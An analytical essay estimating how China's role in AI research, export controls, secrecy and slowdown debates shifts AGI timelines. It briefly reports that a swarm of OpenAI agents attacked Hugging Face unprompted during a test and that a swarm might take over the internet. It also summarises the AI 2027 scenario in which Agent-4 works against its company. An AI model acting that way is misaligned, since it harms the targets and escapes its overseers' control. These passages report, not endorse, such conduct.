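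If this loss of output applied to the 35.7% of America's top AI researchers who are of Chinese origin, the top researchers' total output would fall by 0.7–2.1%. With research effort tripling every year, that could delay AGI by at most two to seven days. Losing students could eventually matter more. If America ended up with 15% fewer Chinese-origin researchers and nobody replaced them, the delay could reach 18 days. But a PhD takes about five years, so this would hardly affect a forecast of AGI in 2028.

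The decline has probably continued since 2019. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure covers people from every country, so tension with China can explain only part of the drop. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it is now very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

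China also restricts travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In 2026 China reportedly stopped two executives of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the company's sale to Meta (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*, 2026). Rules like these make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from American ones in person, so their main effect is probably to slow China down.

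American sanctions also cover hundreds of Chinese universities and companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note in *The Wire China* that these include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. In 2026 American lawmakers proposed banning all research collaboration with China, according to a *Science* news report cited in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026).

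In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, said they would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. They reversed the decision four days later and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed body, had already called for a boycott. It still refuses to count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when it assesses scientists. The Wire China reports that the China Computer Federation also called for a boycott, while Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference* reports that the federation accepted the organisers' explanation and did not join the boycott.

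Chinese researchers had presented more papers than American ones at the previous year's conference, so a lasting boycott would remove many papers from the programme. Far fewer would become unavailable, because AI researchers usually post their papers online first.

### The order to block foreigners from Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. It presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

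China was not the stated reason for the order. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, but it thought the problem too minor to justify withdrawing the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government has not published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so the government's reasoning is hard to judge. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind on an AI model. Officials had expanded those powers largely to hold back China, so the rivalry may have contributed indirectly.

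Such an order can slow frontier AI research if it cuts a company's foreign researchers off from the model they use in their work. If it halved the pace of research at one company for a month, that company would lose about two weeks. The first AGI would be delayed by less than that on average, because the company's American competitors could carry on. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the industry from releasing new models. Even then, companies could keep training models, though they would have less income to fund the training.

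Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day after the order. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, complained that such restrictions made AI systems "subject to revocation at any moment". The episode probably helped Chinese companies sell their models, but it did not hold Anthropic back for long. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led Artificial Analysis's ranking of public models with 65 points, 18 more than the best Chinese model.

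### Secrecy

The leading American companies publish much less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported that Google had told its researchers in February 2023 to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. In 2025, Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months, according to the Financial Times.

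China is unlikely to have been the main cause of this secrecy. Chinese models were still far behind in early 2023, and Google was reacting to the success of ChatGPT. American companies would have had the same commercial reasons for secrecy if China had stayed out of AGI research.

Some later secrecy does have more to do with China. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, partly to prevent distillation, but this also keeps it from university researchers and from one another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the chip controls, argues that American companies and their government are moving towards closed development, in which the most capable systems stay private. Alibaba has also kept its large Qwen 4 model closed, according to Tom's Hardware.

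An invented example gives an idea of what secrecy might cost. Suppose that three equally good American companies each find a third of all new methods and keep them secret for six months. Each company then has its own latest methods, but the other two-thirds of what it uses is six months out of date. On average its methods are four months behind where they would be if everyone published at once:

2/3 × 6 months = 4 months

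At the growth rates used earlier for methods and effective compute, four months of progress in methods equals about 1.6 to 1.8 months of overall progress. If China caused a fifth of the secrecy, that share would delay AGI by about ten days.

The actual slowdown could be smaller, because employees change companies and take their knowledge with them. It could also be larger if governments treated AI research as a military secret and stopped researchers from moving or talking to each other.

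### Separate chips and software

Export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools and ready-made routines. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software libraries from CUDA to CANN.

Much of a model's code can stay the same when a lab moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Researchers usually write it in a general framework such as PyTorch, and an adapter passes each operation to Huawei's routines. The difficulty is moving code that engineers have tuned to a particular chip. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 with its own low-level routines for moving data between Nvidia chips and for calculating with less precise numbers.

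Engineers have to rewrite such routines for a processor with different memory and arithmetic units. They also have to replace the software that lets chips exchange data, and check that small differences in rounding do not spoil training. Some faults appear only after thousands of chips have run together for days or weeks.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 later showed that such a run was possible.

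Reliable public figures for the engineering time are hard to find. If a laboratory assigned 15% of its technical staff to the move for a year, and people account for a third of research effort, the laboratory would lose about 5% of its effort and fall at most 17 days further behind. Failed training runs and slower chips could easily delay it more.

Americans do not have to do this work. They already write software for several kinds of chip, because Google and Amazon design their own as alternatives to Nvidia's. Separate software reduces what Americans can gain from China, since a routine written for an Ascend chip is of little use on an Nvidia one. But a mathematical idea such as compressed attention memory works on both.

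Chip companies may also lose money they would have spent on research. The Cairo Review essay puts the cost of the controls to chip and equipment makers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and says China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. These losses and restrictions could slow the development of better chips for everyone. For now, though, demand for advanced chips from American companies exceeds what factories can make, so Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of the chips it is barred from selling to China.

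### Whether scarcity leads to better methods

If the chip shortage pushes Chinese researchers to find methods that American companies then use, a restriction that slowed China might even make AGI arrive slightly sooner.

Chinese models are not generally more efficient to run. According to Hindustan Times, Du Zheng and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get essentially the same result. GLM-5.2 also cost more than Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems on a software engineering benchmark, despite its low price per token. Developers who lack chips for training may compensate in other ways, some of which use a lot of computing when the model runs.

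### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could delay American companies by years. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips. They thought replacing the island's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC has since begun making Nvidia chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now. But in 2025 those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects a processor to its memory.

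Existing chips would keep working, so AI research would not stop. The equation from the section on research effort gives a rough estimate of the delay. The table assumes that effort normally triples every year, that λ is 0.5, and that a war stops all growth in effort for three years.

| Time left until AGI when the war begins | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months |
| 2 years | 19 months |
| 3 years | 28 months |
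| 5 years | 34 months |

If AGI is only a year away, researchers can do most of the remaining work with the chips they already have. The delay would be longer if the final training run needed a much larger cluster than anyone had, or if the war damaged data centres and electricity supplies. It would be shorter if factories elsewhere could expand within the three years.

China claimed Taiwan long before it entered AGI research, so only the additional risk of war counts as an effect of its entry. The Cairo Review essay argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. The essay also warns of attacks on the data centres that train the most advanced models. But Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips that come from the same Taiwanese factories, so a war would hurt them too. American controls weaken this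 deterrent by reducing the number of Taiwanese chips that China can use.

If competition over AI raised the chance of a war three years before AGI by one percentage point, the expected delay would be 1% of 28 months, or about nine days. A ten-point increase would raise the expected delay to nearly three months, enough to cancel most or all of the one to three months that China's extra research effort might save.

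## Whether China's progress rules out an American slowdown

A close rival can make AGI arrive sooner without contributing any research, if it stops the leaders from slowing down. This was mostly theoretical until 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to slow down.

### The proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the work of building its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

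Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Now there is a lot to study, and he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe and let outsiders check the results.

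His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

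China is the main limit on this plan. In January, Amodei said that America couldn't slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). In a passage Qian quotes from the September essay, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and that if they slow down by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

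### How much delay the lead allows

Write T for the number of months American developers would need to reach AGI at full speed, L for the Chinese lag and D for the length of a deliberate American delay. If Chinese laboratories progress at the same speed whatever the Americans do, then:

months until AGI = T + the smaller of D and L

If Chinese laboratories are seven months behind, the Americans can delay for up to seven months and still finish first. If the Americans delay for 18 months, a Chinese laboratory finishes 11 months before them, and AGI arrives only seven months later than it would have without the delay.

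Amodei's year or two is five to 17 months longer than a seven-month lead allows. Most estimates of the lead range from about four to ten months, depending on the tests and on whether they count unreleased models, so even the high end is less than a year. But these are mostly estimates of the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag matters more here and could be longer.

### If China slows down too

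Chinese laboratories might also slow down if American ones did, because they learn a lot from American models. If they lost everything they gain this way, the possible delay would rise from about seven months to 13 or 14, which is ChinaTalk's estimate for a China unable to follow American laboratories. A delay of one year would then be possible, but not a delay of two.

A partial loss is more likely. If each month of American delay costs China c months, the longest delay that keeps the Americans ahead is:

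D = L / (1 − c)

The table gives this delay for different leads, assuming that China can lose at most 6.5 months in total. That is roughly ChinaTalk's estimate of how much time China saves by following the United States.

| American lead | China keeps its speed | China loses a quarter of each month | China loses half of each month | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 10.5 |
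| 7 months | 7 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 months | 10 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

The upper limit may be too high, since Chinese laboratories would keep what they have already learned. It could also be too low if export controls shrink their share of the world's chips.

Past progress gives some support to the idea that China would slow down too. American models began to improve much faster in 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Chinese models did not fall further behind, so their progress must have sped up soon afterwards. Following the Americans would explain this, but so would the growing supply of chips and published methods in both countries.

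American companies' defences against distillation may provide a better test. OpenAI reported that its own testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If Chinese models now fall further behind, they probably depended heavily on American ones. The delay of Zhipu's flagship model could be an early sign, although the new chip rule will make any later delays hard to interpret.

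Copying could also continue despite the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer Chinese users access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

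One objection is that Chinese laboratories are unusually good at finding efficient methods and could continue without American help. ChinaTalk doubts this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better methods faster.

### Which kind of slowdown would delay AGI

Governments could limit the compute that companies use for developing new models. ChinaTalk points out that this would cost the Americans less of their lead than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. With effective compute growing 12- to 15-fold a year, halving a company's training compute sets it back by about three months:

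ln(2) / ln(12) = 0.28 years, or ln(2) / ln(15) = 0.26 years

The setback could eventually be about twice as long if the limit also slowed research into better methods. The setback from such a limit would still fit within a seven-month lead.

Companies could instead build models at the usual speed and test them for longer before release. According to ChinaTalk, American regulation is moving in this direction. If companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have older models to copy, so the true American lead might last or even grow. But the companies would still build AGI at about the same time. Any delay would come mainly from lost sales, which would leave them less money for research.

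### Using the compute advantage

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's advantage in compute matters more than its lead of a few months. He estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this 3.5-fold advantage would make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. Those two ratios imply a λ of about 0.5, the value used earlier for research effort.

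An American laboratory that had used up its whole lead could therefore match its Chinese rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute. It could use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

This is a good argument that slowing down would not leave America helpless, but it doesn't make a longer delay possible. If two laboratories are equally advanced and progress at the same speed, they reach AGI together, at about the date the Chinese one would have reached it anyway. Extra American compute can keep America ahead, but it can't delay that date unless Chinese progress slows.

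Parrack also thinks that a steadier pace might not slow America down. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and more careful work might have prevented some of these delays. If he is right, a steadier pace would make AI development safer but would hardly change when AGI arrives.

Theft of a leading model could erase the lead that leaves room for a delay. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND to argue that the companies are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state. He counts time to improve their security among the benefits of pacing.

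### Widening the lead first

Several people in Washington told Qian that America should first get further ahead and would then feel more comfortable with pacing. Amodei holds a version of this view and supports stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies mainly need to avoid wasting the advantage they already have.

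Measures that slow China make a longer delay possible. If chip controls raised the lag from seven months to nine, the Americans could wait two months longer. Speeding up American research doesn't have this effect. Suppose American developers are on course for AGI in June 2029 and a Chinese laboratory for January 2030. If the Americans speed up enough to finish in March 2029, their lead grows from seven months to ten, but they still have to finish before January 2030 to be first. If they then decide not to slow down, AGI arrives three months earlier than it would have.

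Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. She asked the people she met how far ahead America would have to be to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. She thinks the problem is more about psychology than capability. When benchmarks show China behind, people worry instead about its electricity, engineers, data or how widely its companies use AI, most of which have little effect on the frontier.

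The debate over California's SB 1047 supports her view. In early 2024 the best Chinese models were more than a year behind American ones, about twice the recent gap, and the bill's opponents still warned that it would let China take the lead. But AI was less capable then, and Amodei himself saw little point in slowing down in 2023. A large lead might persuade more people to support a slowdown now that some of the companies want to use a lead for that purpose.

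### Arguments for and against racing

Many American officials oppose any slowdown. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks complained that President Biden's order on AI had held back American companies without Biden considering whether China would restrain its own. In September 2026, President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because of the good that AI could do.

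Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against each country's interest. In the simple version of the race, however, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so it does better by racing whatever its rival does.

The result changes if racing is dangerous for everyone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a race by either country brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that both rate at −10. If the rival holds back, the two choices are worth:

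racing: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

holding back: 3

If the rival races, they are worth:

racing: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4

holding back: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2

Each country now does best by doing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

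*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Chinese government's spending is consistent with that view, but the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot want to build AGI. These founders could reach it during a long American pause even if the government never decided to race.

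A slowdown may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the argument that safety researchers need more capable models to study, so slowing AI progress would also slow safety progress. Amodei replies that current models already give these researchers plenty to learn.

### What the two governments have agreed

Amodei's plan ends with international coordination, and a letter from AI company employees also asked for an international effort. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

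ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcements are otherwise nearly identical. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither commits to slowing anything down.

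In October, experts told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that they did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive AI rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

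On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was somewhat more ambitious, expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. By 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

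China publicly favours talks. Its foreign ministry said after the September summit that all parties could strengthen exchanges and seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. These statements do not commit China to slower development, and its leaders would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for such a commitment. Amodei wants America to keep the controls while it negotiates.

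China's own rules would not delay AGI much either. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content rules, and many have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public, so regulators can delay a chatbot's release, but these rules don't stop a laboratory from training a more capable model.

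### Checking that both sides slow down

The incident channel needs fairly little checking. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A mutual slowdown would need much more checking, because each side would gain by secretly continuing.

Inspectors can't count AI capability as they count missiles and aircraft, but they can count chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the saved parameters matched those records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret supply.

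Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

This works only for data centres that the inspectors know about, and smuggling has already made it harder to know where China's chips are.

Choosing what to limit is also difficult. Qian cites estimates that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while later stages of training rose from 5% to 55%. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore miss most training compute. In reinforcement learning, models spend much of their time generating answers, which can look much like serving customers when seen from outside.

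Amodei's embedded evaluators could see such differences from inside a company. They might also check compliance with the legal "speed limit" he proposed in November for AI systems that build other AI systems. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this limit to itself. But neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its best laboratories, where they could learn the most valuable methods.

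A lead makes imperfect checks more acceptable to the Americans. Suppose both sides have stopped, America is seven months ahead, and China secretly resumes at full speed. If the Americans find out after four months, they are still three months ahead. China has no such margin. Any American cheating would leave it further behind, so it may need faster and more reliable checks than America does.

### Whether America would have slowed down without China

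Amodei's remarks suggest that Anthropic would have supported a longer slowdown if China had stayed out of AGI research. But Anthropic's support would not have been enough to bring one about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also wants AI to develop more slowly, but said in January that this would require coordination. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have competed for customers and investors, and would have needed legal permission to agree on limits. Trump's opposition to AI rules also fits his wider dislike of regulation.

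If China had not entered AGI research, though, politicians would have lacked their main argument against a law binding all American companies equally. Such a law might also have been easier to enforce, because nearly every laboratory near the frontier would have been in America or an allied country.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much this could shorten timelines. It is based on a slowdown that would have lasted 18 months without China, the middle of Amodei's range. The probabilities are invented because there is no good way to measure them.

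| Chance of a slowdown without China | AGI comes earlier if America still slows down by 7 months | AGI comes earlier if America doesn't slow down at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 20% | 2.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 9 months |

If the chance is 20%, this effect is about as large as the one to three months that China's extra research might save, and at 50% it is much larger. The loss could be smaller if American politics changes. According to Parekh, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. That may make a law on pacing more likely, but Trump could veto it.

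## How published forecasts account for China

A forecaster can include China as a factor in when AGI will arrive, or extend trends that Chinese research has already influenced. Among published forecasts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the scenario from the AI Futures group, gives China the largest role, but China affects the scenario's plot more than its dates.

### The Chinese project in AI 2027

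The scenario *AI 2027* follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. DeepCent stands for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government then starts to merge the country's AI projects around DeepCent and sends over 80% of new chips to a data centre at a nuclear power plant. By August 2027 DeepCent uses nearly all of China's AI compute, which is 10% of the world's total, while OpenBrain has 20%.

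The merger mostly changes what China uses its chips for. In *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, Romeo Dean expects China to keep about 13% of world compute, but he expects the share of world compute it uses to develop AGI to rise from 2 or 3% (he gives both figures) in late 2024 to 12% at the end of 2027. The world's stock of AI chips grows about twelvefold in that time, so China's AGI developers would end up with roughly 50 to 70 times as much compute as in late 2024.

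Dean forecasts that the main American AGI developers will be using 65% of the world's compute by then, so China would add about 18% to their compute. That is close to the 20% in the earlier worked case, which saved two to three months over five years. A crash programme that began a year before AGI would have much less time to help, and would save about three weeks if effort tripled every year and λ were 0.5. Even that saving requires the leading company to be able to use the programme's discoveries, which it might not be able to do in the scenario because DeepCent works in secret.

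### The theft and the American response

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is an unreleased model that has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, the fictional leading US lab. Spies with an employee's access copy the weights in under two hours. By August, the Chinese lab DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six. But it moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

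OpenBrain still has its model, so the theft does not directly slow the company. The government tightens security and later requires security clearances, which force out some foreign employees. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this does the company little harm, because AI does most of the research by then.

In the AI 2027 scenario, fear of China could speed up OpenBrain's research. Under a contingency plan, the US government would seize other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. If the rest of its research effort grew in proportion, and research speed rose with the square root of total effort (λ = 0.5), its research would be about 1.6 times as fast.

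China's biggest effect in *AI 2027* is to give OpenBrain a reason not to pause. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and asks to shelve it. Opponents reply that DeepCent, the company's Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The argument about pacing applies here too, since OpenBrain's lead would allow a delay of two months at most.

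Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated their dates with a method that doesn't require an estimate of China's contribution. They started with METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of coding task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. They extended that trend, allowed for differences between METR's tests and real work, and arrived at a superhuman coder in March 2027. For later milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need and how much AI would speed them up. Their dates reflect the year they considered most likely, and their median was somewhat later.

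### Whether the scenario gave China the right weight

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than half the scenario's 12%. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The 11.5% that *Europe 2031* cites from the same data is a share of electrical power, not computing power.

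If China supplied 5% of world research effort, it would add 5.3% to the rest of the world's effort. With effort tripling every year, that could bring AGI forward by at most about half a month, compared with 1.4 months for a 12% share.

Other critics thought the scenario underrated China. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post, complains that Dean's forecast of chip production basically ignores the country, and points to a Huawei system that links many chips into one powerful machine. AI Futures Project says this system needs about twice as much chip and memory area as Nvidia's for the same performance. It also estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that sanctions raised their cost of compute by about 60%. Together these figures imply that American companies got 6.4 times as much compute:

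4 × 1.6 = 6.4

The group's argument about talent is weaker. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in researchers, all as good as the best people alive, would make progress only 25 times as fast. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times would barely register. But a smooth curve through those numbers has an exponent of about 0.47, and four times the talent would then nearly double the speed of progress:

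4^0.47 = 1.9

Even an exponent of 0.2 would make progress 32% faster. The group makes a better argument when it doubts that China has such an advantage at all, since America recruits from the whole world.

AI Futures Project thinks that China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 can therefore give China a small role, while one who expects it in 2040 has to account for a much stronger China.

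### The 2026 updates

The group's 2026 forecasts rely on measured progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) explains that the original model used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder would require. Neither measure separates Chinese contributions from anyone else's. If Anthropic trained a model with a Chinese method, the improvement would count as Anthropic's progress. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier, but that change doesn't show whether China contributed.

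The November update assumes no substantial slowdown, so it leaves out China's influence on whether Americans agree to slow down, which may be China's largest effect. Its forecast would therefore be the same whether American companies kept going because of China or because of each other.

Forecasters account for China when they predict who will lead. Anthropic thinks stricter policy on chips and distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027, a level it associates with Claude Fable 5. A Chinese model that reached that level in March 2027 would arrive about nine months after Fable 5's release. These forecasts are useful for estimating China's lag, but they don't imply a date for AGI.

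### Metaculus before and after R1

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, was roughly 2030 and had not moved dramatically in the preceding months. In July 2026 the median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", an easier standard. The 2030 figure is too approximate, and the definitions differ too much, to measure a change of a few months, but there is no sign of a large, lasting move towards earlier dates.

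That does not mean R1 had no effect. Forecasters may have partly expected it. Suppose that in December 2024 they saw a 60% chance of a strong Chinese reasoning model, and thought that such a model would bring AGI forward by three months. Their average date would already include 1.8 of those months. When R1 came out, they would move it by only the remaining 1.2:

(1 − 0.6) × 3 months = 1.2 months

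Forecasters may also have thought that R1's effects cancelled out, with better public methods speeding research up and lower prices reducing American revenue.

A large shift in forecasts would have been just as hard to interpret. OpenAI had announced striking results for its o3 model in December 2024, and R1 came out in the same week as President Trump's inauguration and the Stargate announcement. Any of these could have contributed to the shift.

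### Questions that would isolate the effect

Forecasters could give two dates for AGI, each assuming a different outcome of an event that affects China, such as the American decisions on rented chips due after February 2027. A panel might give a median of December 2030 if officials refuse most licences and October 2030 if they grant them. This would suggest that the panel expects Chinese access to those chips to bring AGI forward by two months.

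Even this comparison could be misleading. Officials might refuse more licences if AI were advancing alarmingly fast, and refusals would then be correlated with early AGI without causing it. A court ruling on whether the government can legally restrict rentals would be a better condition, because the judges' decision should depend much less on the pace of AI.

Asking forecasters when AGI would arrive if a Chinese company built it first would be a misleading way to measure China's effect on timelines. If the AI Futures Project is right about chips, China's chances of building AGI first improve in the 2030s, so the scenarios in which it does are mostly ones where AGI arrives late. The answers could therefore make China appear to delay AGI even if its research had sped up progress in every one of those scenarios.

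### Expert opinion about a race

Some experts have cited the rivalry when explaining their forecasts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. It asked when computers capable of subjective experience, or "digital minds", would exist, not when AGI would arrive. Respondents included 18 digital minds specialists, 18 experts in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics.

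Caviola and Saad list "the prospect of a US-China AI race" among the factors affecting AI timelines that participants mentioned in written comments on the dates they forecast. They do not report how many people mentioned it, so it may have been only one. They also do not say whether the prospect of a race led participants to expect earlier or later dates, though another item on the list refers to American government actions that "have shortened timelines". Earlier dates seem more likely, but the comments are opinions from people who could not observe a world without the race. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

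### Past mistakes about Chinese AI

People who think about AI risk have misjudged China before. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists predictions that its writer considers wrong. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another forum member had written that China lacked the resources to compete with America to develop AGI and had no interest in doing so.

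Leahy replied that his remark came from a podcast two years earlier, when, in his view, only Americans were stoking a race. He said he had since changed his mind, and compared the criticism to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession, just because there was one in 2008. This defence is fair if he was describing the situation at the time, but not if he meant his remark as a reason to ignore China in future plans.

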